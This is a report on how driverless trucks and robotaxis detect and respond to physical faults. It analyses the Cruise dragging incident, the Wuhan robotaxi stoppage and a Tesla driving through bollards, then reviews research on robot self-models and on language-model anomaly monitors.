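Aurora started driverless deliveries in May 2025. A couple of weeks later, the truck maker Paccar asked for an observer to return to the cab, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). An Aurora spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers did not drive, but helped a truck resume its trip after it had pulled itself over. One reason trucks pulled over was rain, because Aurora had not yet validated the system for it. These stops are evidence that a truck can leave traffic by itself, but the trucks were undamaged.

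In July 2026, Aurora introduced trucks that do not need anyone in the cab. If a tyre bursts, the company sends someone to help. On longer routes, a roadside specialist may ride in the back seat, which would shorten the wait.

At the end of June 2026, Kodiak had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region. Kodiak (2026) reports that some pull three trailers, are 50 metres long and weigh up to 275,000 pounds (125 tonnes). If one of these stopped on a shoulder that fits an ordinary truck, its last trailer could still be in the lane. Kodiak makes a separate safety case for each operating environment, and considered 93% of its highway case materially complete at the end of August, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

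Trucks therefore already operate without drivers, but the number of them does not show how well they respond to gross physical faults. To show that, the companies would have to publish how many tyres burst or wheels came loose, how long each truck took to respond, and where it stopped.

### Remote assistants and passengers

A remote assistant could in principle notice a fault that the vehicle has missed, but usually only after the vehicle has requested help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to US Senator Edward Markey, says that Aurora's specialists respond to triggers from the truck and can offer information or advice but cannot drive. During a fault, they receive a description of it, the state of the vehicle and its sensor feeds. This helps them check a fault that the truck has declared, but a fault that the truck never detects, such as a smoking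 bearing, does not trigger a request for help.

Delay also limits what an assistant can do. May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, told the senator in a reply released alongside Interiano's that the delay between vehicle and assistant is typically 100 to 140 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels about 3 to 4 metres in that time, and nearly 140 metres more if the assistant then needs five seconds to understand the scene. An assistant is therefore too slow to help with a burst tyre, but can help decide whether a stopped truck may continue.

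Aurora requires the truck to stay safe on its own if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waabi's *From Closed Course to Public Roads* takes a similar position on the company's trucks, because remote systems are not dependable enough for real-time control.

Passengers can feel a wobble or smell burning even when the taxi has no data connection, but they have few ways to report it. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) describes "Pull Over" commands in Waymo and Tesla taxis, a separate stop button in Tesla's Cybercab, and a button in Zoox vehicles that calls support staff. A pull-over command signals that someone wants to stop, but not why, so a taxi with a loose wheel might treat the request as an ordinary drop-off, let the passenger out and drive away.

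Engadget's advice on warning signs covers swerving, sudden braking, strange routes and screen glitches, but omits smoke, burning smells and vibration, the signs a passenger is best placed to notice. Operators could ask passengers why they want to stop and keep the taxi parked if the answer suggests damage.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a Baidu service, began stopping on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). After a preliminary investigation, police said a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 taxis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles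 had hit some of the taxis from behind.

The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu Guanggu, a passenger on an elevated ring road, called customer service and got no answer while the app showed the trip as active. After about 30 minutes, an automated message mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

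Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that lost communication with Baidu's central system was a more likely cause than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days later, states that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping in place. This explanation fits Lu's account, though it is not an official finding. His car could evidently drive off the carriageway, so probably no physical fault required it to stop there.

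Assistance centres are especially vulnerable to simultaneous stops. Suppose each of 100 taxis needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes five minutes. On average, this creates 50 minutes of work an hour, which three assistants can handle easily. If all 100 taxis ask at once, the three assistants need almost three hours to help them all. Hiring more assistants won't help if the connection has failed.

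China suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles after the stoppage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft national standard completed in June would require a vehicle to respond appropriately using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This requirement is right for a lost connection, because a working car can usually drive itself to a better place to stop.

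Physical conditions can also affect a whole fleet at once. If the temperature falls from 20°C to −10°C overnight, the gauge pressure in a typical car tyre drops by about 15%. Tyres that were already a little soft could then fall below the fault threshold on many taxis the same morning. A check before the taxis leave the depot would catch most of these faults.

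## The 2023 Cruise collision: a response based on a wrong diagnosis

A system can respond appropriately to the situation it has diagnosed and still cause harm because the diagnosis is wrong. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a less severe collision, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

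Most of the technical evidence comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the causes. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's report with a California regulator, attached to a law firm's report on the company's dealings with officials. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light. They are still far better evidence than Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, which left out the dragging.

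### From the first impact to the final stop

The taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her without braking. The times below count from when the taxi touched her.

| Seconds | What happened | What the taxi's software did |
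|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | Predicted that neither would enter the taxi's path |
| −0.78 | She landed in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead | Did not brake |
| −0.3 | She lay in front of the taxi | Classified her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi reached 19.1 mph | Began braking and steering to avoid an unidentified object |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | Detected a collision, but placed it on the side of the taxi |
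| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Continued braking, with the anti-lock system active |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped | Looked for a place to pull over |
| 1.83 | The taxi moved off with her underneath | Began the pullover, which reached 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Her body resisted the taxi's movement | Continued the pullover, with traction control active |
| 5.8 | The wheels had turned by different amounts | Diagnosed a malfunction and began to stop |
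| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest | Stayed there |

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, but it started about half a second later. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because people typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier seconds, when she was crossing the taxi's lane. The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during that time because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. Neither account of the collision explains the dragging, which happened after the taxi had stopped.

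### How the software misplaced the pedestrian

Cruise's software detected a collision when a combination of signals crossed a threshold. It then estimated the severity from what the taxi had hit and which side of the taxi had hit it. The taxi would have made an emergency stop if the software had identified a frontal impact. Instead, the software identified a side impact, which it treated as less severe, and responded with an "outermost lane stop", in which the taxi moves to the edge of the road before parking.

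When choosing a response, the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a pedestrian, so it did not need to recognise the object as a person. Its mistake was to misjudge the pedestrian's location.

The software located an impact using the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand, mainly with lidar. The pedestrian was lying close to the front of the taxi, where the taxi's own body blocked much of the lidar's view. The lidar could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it.

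The force of the impact would have been a weak clue to its location. If a car of mass M hits a person of mass m at speed v, and the person ends up moving with it, the car slows by

Δv = mv / (M + m)

A 1,700 kg car that hits a 70 kg person loses about 4% of its speed. At the taxi's speed, that is 0.7 mph, and the taxi was already braking. This may be why Cruise relied on tracking, although the public report redacts the details of the impact sensors.

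The taxi's left-side camera had a better view, showing the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the taxi, but never classified or tracked them. Exponent's published findings do not explain why. Tracking software generally needs several matching detections before it accepts that an object is real, for the same reason that a fault definition has a persistence time. A brief detection of part of a body may not have been enough. Even a steady track would have helped only if Cruise had designed the software to use it when deciding whether to move.

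A map error also contributed. The taxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, as the software required, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software tried to move the taxi there. A correct map would probably have kept the taxi still, but only because of the lane it was in. If it had stopped in an inner lane, the same wrong diagnosis would have made it drive to the outermost lane even with a perfect map.

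### What stopped the taxi

The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to Luu, who published notes on the law firm's report. It ended after about 20 feet (6 metres) because of a monitor Cruise had designed to detect vehicle malfunctions.

Exponent attributes the stop to a growing difference in rotation between the left rear wheel and the others. Koopman describes the left front wheel spinning at perhaps 20 mph. Both could be right, because the taxi was based on the front-wheel-drive Chevrolet Bolt. The left front wheel could have spun while the pedestrian's legs held back the left rear one.

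According to Luu, Cruise's engineers reported the next day that the system had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. But the sensor was working, and the wheels really were turning at different speeds. The supposed failure put the taxi into what Cruise calls a degraded state, in which a malfunction has reduced its ability to drive. Exponent describes the resulting stop as immediate, but it took three seconds, and Koopman points out that this degraded state calls for gradual slowing.

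Like Hakuto-R's software, the taxi's software treated a correct reading as a sensor fault. The mistake did less harm because the taxi responded to the supposed fault by stopping. If the software had been able to ignore the suspect sensor and estimate speed from the other three wheels, which would normally be an improvement, the taxi might have kept going.

By then there were several clues that something was under the taxi. The anti-lock brakes had activated as the front wheel ran over the pedestrian, the camera picture had moved up and down, and traction control had activated on a street where the taxi should have had plenty of grip. Nothing in Exponent's public account suggests that Cruise's software combined these clues the way the crew of Qantas flight 32 combined theirs.

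### Why the pullover was unsafe

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. Pulling over was still an unsafe control action, because it makes sense after a scrape with another car but not when a person is under the vehicle.

The safety of this command depended on locating the person, but Cruise's design issued it when the sensors were least able to do so. The taxi also moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping, which left no time for new information. Even a real side impact would have been a poor reason to move so soon, because someone hit by the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels.

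Staying stopped in the road also has risks. Cruise's taxis had blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced Cruise's decision to design the taxis to move out of the way.

A simple calculation shows how sure the software would need to be before moving. Let p be the probability that someone is under the taxi or against it, and h the probability that moving would then seriously injure them. Let s be the probability that staying put leads to a serious injury, for example because another vehicle hits the taxi. If the risk after pulling over is negligible, moving is safer only when

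p < s / h

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.5 and s is 1 in 10,000 for a stop of a few minutes on a 25 mph street. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 5,000. Software that has just registered contact with a possible pedestrian could hardly justify an estimate that low. On an unlit motorway, s might be 1 in 50, which raises the limit to 4% and makes the decision much harder.

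### Which single change would have prevented the dragging?

Correctly identifying the impact as frontal would have been enough to trigger an emergency stop. To do this reliably, Cruise might have needed to add sensors around the bumper of every taxi, such as low cameras or contact strips. The taxi would still pull over after side impacts, so the change would rarely delay traffic, but it also would not protect someone who was hit by the side of the taxi and then fell under it.

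A check under the taxi would also have worked if it had come before the taxi moved. Cameras beneath the floor would get dirty, and a branch or a lump of snow could cause a false alarm. Remote assistants could do the check instead. They connected to the taxi within five seconds, but the pullover had already begun. According to Luu, one told Cruise's internal review that they saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bump. Koopman argues that a short wait for their help would have been justified. Waiting would block a lane, and it would require enough staff to respond quickly and a rule for what to do if the connection failed.

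The simplest change would have been for the taxi to stay stopped after any contact with a person. Cruise would not have needed new sensors, because the software had detected a collision and was treating the object as a pedestrian. Other road users would bear most of the burden. The taxi would block the road after harmless contacts, even with a rolling bin, since unidentified objects count as people. Someone might be able to immobilise a taxi just by slapping its side. The rule would also need exceptions for level crossings and fires.

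Staying put is the best of the three because it would have worked despite the wrong diagnosis. A remote assistant could then decide when the taxi may leave, which would limit the delays. If nobody could connect, the taxi would wait for someone to reach it. In San Francisco, emergency workers knew exactly where the pedestrian was but still asked the remote assistants not to move the taxi, then used heavy rescue tools to free her.

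### What would a human driver have done?

Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". It offered no research to support this, but when it considered whether a driver could have avoided the collision, it cited studies of reaction times and allowed for glare and blocked views. On that question it also compared the taxi with "reasonable" drivers, a lower standard than "alert and attentive".

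Real drivers do not always meet the higher standard. In February 2009, an SUV hit a man in Queens, New York, and a van then ran over him. The van dragged him nearly 20 miles to Brooklyn, apparently without its driver realising. As in San Francisco, the first collision had left the victim in the path of another vehicle. A driver who felt a bump but saw no one may assume it was a pothole or debris, and the driver of a heavy lorry may feel very little.

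This case shows that people can make the same mistake as Cruise's software, but it doesn't show how often they do. To estimate that, researchers would also need to count the drivers who ran over someone and stopped at once, and those cases get much less attention than one in which a driver drags a body across a city.

Exponent's conclusion still seems right for this collision. The pedestrian tumbled over the Nissan and landed directly in front of the taxi, so an attentive driver would very probably have seen her before feeling the bump. The taxi's sensors had also detected her more than 38 seconds before the impact and tracked her most of the way across the road. A driver who saw someone fall in front of the car and then disappear would suspect that the person was underneath it. The software did not make that inference when it lost track of her.

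However, knowing about an impact does not guarantee a good response. The Nissan's driver braked to a stop after hitting the pedestrian, then fled.

Cruise met with NHTSA the next morning, and someone at the meeting remarked that, with a pedestrian underneath, "the last thing you would want to do is move". Luu reports that participants disagree about whether a Cruise employee or a regulator said it first, but generally recall that the other side agreed. The rule is a good example of implicit knowledge because everyone found it obvious once they pictured the situation, yet the software had moved the taxi.

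### The recall

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted in NHTSA's summary, the collision-detection system could make a vehicle pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

Cruise said at the time that a vehicle with the updated software would have stayed where it was on 2 October. In a later statement, it wrote only that the update addressed "the underlying issues". Cruise did not say in either statement whether the new software locates impacts more accurately or keeps the vehicle still when the location is uncertain. Locating impacts more accurately would prevent a repeat of this error, while keeping the vehicle still when uncertain would also cover errors nobody had seen yet. The recall describes the defect as pulling over when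 this "is not the desired post-collision response", which implies that Cruise kept the manoeuvre for other collisions.

There is little evidence of how well the update worked on the road. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before the company had resumed driverless service.

### The Tesla that drove through posts in Austin

A Tesla robotaxi also drove on after hitting something in August 2026, but nobody was hurt. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) describes a passenger's video of a Model Y with nobody in the driver's seat. The car had turned into a corner of an Austin junction closed off by flexible plastic posts. It stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and waited. Then it pushed through the posts with a thunk and drove on. Street View images show that the posts had been there since at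 least February 2024.

Electrek argues that the car must have detected the posts, because it stopped for them several times, and that its mistake was deciding to drive through them. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* suggests that the car failed to identify a fixed obstacle. Electrek's explanation fits the video better, but a car may also hesitate because it cannot find a route. Electrek also says the car cannot tell plastic from concrete, but the video does not show that either.

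It is also unclear whether the car made the final move by itself. Tesla told Senator Markey in March that its remote operators can take direct control as a last resort, according to TechSpot. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. A slow push through the posts could have come from a remote operator driving the car, software following an operator's approval, or software acting alone.

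Remote operators have hit obstacles before. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* cites a count of five collisions in Tesla's reports to NHTSA, including one with a metal fence at 8 mph and one with a construction barrier at 9 mph. The collisions it describes do not include the one with the Austin posts. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how often remote control goes wrong. None of the seven companies that answered Markey's questions disclosed that figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

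If a remote operator drove the car through the posts or approved the move, the incident would be evidence against relying on operators to check a car after a collision like Cruise's. An operator may misjudge what the cameras show and cannot feel whether the car is dragging something. If the software acted alone, the fault was in how it detected the posts or decided that hitting them was acceptable.

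A person who has seen that they hit a plastic post, and knows that it bends, can reasonably drive on. But a post can also break off and lodge under the car, and none of the published accounts mention anyone checking. Tesla's reports to NHTSA state when a remote operator was driving, so a report on this incident could show whether one was, though it might not show whether someone had approved the manoeuvre without taking control.

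## Detecting faults that nobody listed

Cruise's software had no fault definition for a person trapped under the taxi. Engineers could add one afterwards, but they can't be sure they have thought of every such case. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect damage without defining each fault in advance. One approach gives a machine a model of its own body, so its software can detect when the body stops moving as predicted. Another sends a description of the situation to an AI model trained on huge amounts of human writing and images, and asks whether anything is wrong.

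### How a robot learns its own shape

A self-model is a model of a machine's body that the machine's software builds or corrects from the results of the machine's movements. The taxi's steering residual also relies on a model, but that model never changes. The residual can therefore show that the taxi isn't turning as expected, but not what the taxi's body is now like.

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a robot that could do both. It had four legs, eight motorised joints, and sensors for the joint angles and the tilt of its body. Its software worked in a loop:

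1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software generates 15 candidate models of the body that might explain the measurements.
3. It simulates many possible movements on all the candidates, and picks the movement on which their predictions differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software uses the result to improve the candidates.
5. After 16 movements, the software plans a way of walking with the most accurate candidate.

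If the sensors later record something unexpected, the loop starts again.

The third step keeps the number of movements small. Suppose two candidate models fit the measurements, one with four sound legs and one with a short right front leg. If both predict a tilt of 5 degrees when the robot lifts its left rear leg, that movement can't distinguish them. If one predicts that pushing down with the right front leg will tilt the body by 8 degrees and the other predicts 2, a single push can. Using few movements matters because a damaged robot can't safely experiment for long. Bongard told Scientific American that it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

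The researchers compared this method with two others that made 16 random movements. Choosing the movements produced a model with the correct arrangement of body parts in 13 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 and 8 for the random methods. They then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. The average error in the estimated length was 2.2 cm with chosen movements, and 4.6 and 5.6 cm with random ones. With the revised model, the robot found a new gait that let it move forward again.

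Engineers who use a self-model no longer have to list faults, but they still have to choose what the model can represent. The researchers hadn't given the robot a definition of a broken leg, but they had decided which parts of its model could change. After the damage, the software could alter the model's limb lengths but not how the limbs were connected, so it could represent a short leg but not a loose joint or a branch caught between two legs.

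### Recovering without a diagnosis

A robot can also recover without working out what has broken. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used a six-legged robot that estimated its walking speed with a depth camera. Before the robot walked, they simulated millions of gaits and stored about 13,000 good ones in a map, arranged by how long each leg spends on the ground.

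When the robot's speed drops, its software picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures the speed. It then adjusts the predictions for similar gaits. If a gait that relies on the left middle leg fails, for example, the software lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg. The search ends when a gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed the map still predicts for any gait. If the best remaining prediction is 0.25 metres per second, a measured speed of 0.24 is enough to end the search.

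| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The damaged robot typically needed 66 seconds and eight trials to recover, although one search in 20 took more than 134 seconds. Cully and colleagues also damaged the joints of a robotic arm in 14 ways, and the arm usually adapted within 30 seconds.

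These recoveries are impressive, but the robot's method of detection is crude: it relies on a drop in speed, which a slippery floor would also cause. The ambiguity hardly matters when the robot only needs a gait that works, but a self-driving taxi needs to respond differently to a broken wheel than to ice.

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes self-modelling from control adaptation, in which a robot finds a workable way of moving without first modelling its body. Self-modelling needs more data but can handle very large changes. Control adaptation often assumes that the damaged robot still behaves much like the simulated one. The six-legged robot's search is closer to control adaptation, since its map comes from simulations of an undamaged body.

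Recent self-models often use cameras. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) builds a detailed three-dimensional model of a robot from images. According to the paper, hand-built models take a lot of work and become less accurate as joints wear or break. A camera can show that part of a body is missing, which two tilt sensors can only suggest.

Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, added blur and noise to the images that robots used to model themselves. The robots then did worse at predicting their own shape, planning movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from its background brought performance close to its original level. On a car, the few cameras that could see a wheel would get wet and dirty, which could also degrade their images.

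### Asking whether a scene makes sense

A large language model learns to generate text by training on an enormous amount of writing, and a vision-language model can also take images as input. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to monitor a robot for situations that a person would find odd.

A semantic anomaly is an unusual combination of familiar things. For example, a Tesla reacted to traffic lights being carried on the back of a lorry. The car correctly detected the traffic lights but wrongly treated them as working signals. Nothing on the car was broken, so this wasn't a physical fault, but the method for detecting semantic anomalies led to later attempts to detect failures in the same way.

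In a driving simulator, an object detector turned the camera image into a written list of objects twice a second. A language model received each list with instructions to reason step by step about whether anything on it could cause the car to make a mistake. The model caught 92% of 50 anomalies, including stop signs on billboards and an elephant in the next lane. Two conventional methods caught 30% and 48%. One measured the object detector's uncertainty, and the other measured how much the image differed from normal ones.

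However, the language model raised false alarms on 22% of observations with no anomaly in view, or about 26 a minute at two observations a second. The scoring was also generous, since a single alert while an anomaly was visible counted as a detection.

Many of the errors began with the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When Elhafsi and colleagues supplied correct descriptions, detection rose to 100% and false alarms fell to 8%. But the language model caught only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, whereas the uncertainty-based method caught 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. A language model that receives a false report of four healthy wheels has the same difficulty detecting that the report is wrong.

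### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

A language model that reasons step by step may be too slow for a moving vehicle. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a fast detector to check whether an observation is unusual, then a slower language model to decide whether it is dangerous.

The fast detector uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a description or image. Similar descriptions have similar embeddings. In the simplest version, the detector compares the current embedding e with every embedding eᵢ stored from normal operation:

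similarity = (e · eᵢ) / (|e| |eᵢ|)

A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The detector raises an alarm if the highest similarity it finds is below a limit. In the tests, the researchers set this limit so that about 5% of normal observations would trigger an alarm. The method requires enough recordings of normal driving, but nobody has to define a fault.

After an alarm, the vehicle follows a path that keeps several escape routes open while the language model decides how to respond. A delivery drone, for example, slows down and descends so that it can still reach either a field or a car park. The model then picks one of these landing sites or lets the drone continue.

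In 500 simulated flights, this planner always reached the landing area that the language model chose. An earlier planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. These results depend on the assumption that the answer would arrive within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models from a drone's computer, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason and answer, and GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds. If the answer comes later than planned, the escape routes are no longer guaranteed to be open.

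On simulated driving scenes, the best fast detector caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, while GPT-4, when asked directly, caught 74% with 19%. The fast detector had the advantage of correct object lists from the simulator. A version that worked directly from camera images caught 86%, also with 5% false alarms. But its false alarms rose to 57% when its stored examples came only from routes where no anomaly ever appeared. It treated unfamiliar streets as abnormal, which would make it useless in a taxi new to a city.

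### Tests on vehicles and robots since 2025

Later driving experiments have concentrated on speed and on asking the model a more precise question. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language model beside the main driving software, so that it could hand control to a fail-safe response if it detected a hazard. The model responded in about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than the original version on the same hardware. Part of the improvement came from quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A different form of quantisation reduced the share of anomalies detected to 10.6%, so a change intended only to save computing power can make a monitor miss most anomalies.

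*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) calls ordinary prompting unreliable for safety-critical work and recommends a structured sequence of reasoning instead. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) also structures the task. Its model is given a video that hides what the car did next, and it predicts what the car should do. A fixed rule then compares that prediction with the car's actual path.

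On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of inappropriate actions, compared with 54% when a model judged the video in a single step. False alarms rose from 7% to 12% of normal clips. Like a self-model, the method compares expected motion with actual motion, so it might flag a car that veers out of its lane after losing a wheel. However, the clips tested driving decisions, and the method might not distinguish a bad decision from a broken car.

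Robots that handle objects provide a larger body of evidence. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could judge from recordings if an attempt at a task, such as stacking blocks or inserting parts, had succeeded. It used recordings of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

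The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models did well when they could judge the result from which object had moved, but poorly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On precise assembly tasks, no model scored above 0.60. Cropping the video to the important area raised the best model's overall score by about 0.02. Newer models may do better, but detecting a loose wheel nut also depends on judging physical contact.

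Specialised training helped less than its developers had hoped. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) argued that models generalise badly because examples of failure are scarce, so they altered successful robot movements to create a training set of about 36,000 examples. Their model did well on their own tests, and Navasardyan and colleagues closely reproduced those results. But on the 11 other sources that Navasardyan's team could score, the model reached 0.60, while a general-purpose model of the kind it was built from reached 0.64.

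An unbalanced test set can make a model look more accurate than it is. RoboFAC, another specialised model, had a published accuracy of 81% on a test set in which 80% of the attempts were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored 80%. In FailBench's balanced sample, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures correctly, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

Some detectors read signals inside the robot's control model instead of video. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines an early but less accurate signal with a more accurate one, and adds very little computing time. Identifying the type of failure is harder than detecting it. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), versions of a detector classified failures correctly 54 to 57% of the time on familiar real-robot data, but only 13 to 22% of the time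 on unfamiliar data, where guessing would give 20%.

### An underwater vehicle with a shifted weight

None of those driving or robot tests centres on a vehicle with large physical damage. The closest experiment involves an underwater vehicle out of contact with its operators. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) bases the experiment on real incidents in which a battery slid forward and forced a vehicle's nose down.

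In one simulator, a fixed monitor detects that something is wrong but does not identify the fault. It then gives a language model the vehicle's sensor history, the state of its motors and fins, and the available responses. The prompt describes the symptom without naming the fault. The model must list possible causes and decide whether to continue or to drop a weight and abandon the mission.

The researchers moved the vehicle's centre of gravity forward by either 5 mm or 5 cm. The elevator, the fin that controls pitch, can compensate for the small shift, but with the large one it reaches its 30-degree limit and the nose stays down. They ran 480 trials with one leading model, GPT-5.5, and three smaller models that could run offline.

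| Model | Correct cause among its top three | Continued after a small shift | Aborted after a large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85–90% | 93% cruising, 90% descending | 100% cruising, 33% descending |
| Nemotron | 60–78% | 3% cruising, 7% descending | 97% cruising, 83% descending |
| Gemma 4 | 30–42% | Never | Always |
| GPT-OSS | 10–28% | 53% cruising, 27% descending | 93% cruising, 80% descending |

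GPT-5.5 was clearly the best at diagnosis, and nobody had trained it on this fault for the experiment. But when the large shift happened during a descent, it wrongly continued in about 20 of 30 trials. A diving vehicle should have its nose down and its depth increasing, which partly hides the fault. Gemma 4 made the right decision after every large shift only because it aborted every time.

The weaker models often diagnosed a broken elevator even though the data showed the elevator following its commands. Halba and colleagues conclude that good diagnosis and good decisions did not go together in these trials. A good decision matters more than a correct diagnosis for a vehicle operating alone underwater.

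### A lost wheel and a smoking bearing

The two approaches depend on different sensors, so they would be good at detecting different faults in a driverless taxi.

| Method and input | Wheel lost at 100 km/h | Smoke from a wheel bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-model with motion sensors | Detects the lean and the pull almost at once | Detects little until the wheel drags or wobbles |
| Vision-language model with cameras | May see the wheel rolling away | May recognise smoke if a camera covers that side |
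| Language model with sensor readings | May explain the lean, pull and odd hub speed together | Has little to work with unless there is a temperature sensor |

A self-model could detect the lost wheel without a definition of one, because the taxi would no longer move as predicted. It could also narrow down the cause. A crosswind and a missing front wheel can both pull the taxi to the left, but the taxi would respond differently in each case if it braked lightly and briefly. The taxi has no time for a long series of experiments. At 100 km/h, it would travel 1.8 km in the 66 seconds that the six-legged robot needed. It also needs to stop rather than find a new way of driving.

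A failing bearing is much harder for a self-model to detect. If it adds 30 newtons of drag at 100 km/h, it produces about 830 watts of heat, as much as a small electric heater, in a part the size of a fist. But a 5 km/h headwind would add about the same drag to a typical car, so the software could easily attribute the extra drag to wind while the bearing's grease burned.

A vision-language model is more likely to detect the bearing fault, because smoke from a single wheel is something people photograph and write about. The fault also develops over minutes, which gives the model time to examine many images, whereas it would be too slow to catch the lost wheel. It would still have to distinguish smoke from spray or vapour, and it would have no usable images at night or if no camera faced that wheel.

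### Do these models supply the missing common sense?

A driver who has never seen a bearing fail can still recognise that something is wrong from general knowledge about heat, smoke and wheels. Elhafsi and colleagues argue that language models have absorbed broad knowledge of this kind from human writing. If a vehicle can give a model the relevant evidence, and the model can interpret it correctly and in time, the vehicle should be able to recognise faults that its designers never listed, though each of these steps is open to challenge.

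The first problem is missing evidence, because reasoning cannot recover a signal that nobody measured, such as the smell of a hot bearing. Engineers could add microphones and temperature sensors, but a temperature sensor with a fixed limit would detect a hot bearing without a language model. The model would therefore be most useful for combining clues that mean little separately. There is little evidence on how well models use such extra sensor data. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but its tests used only images and instructions.

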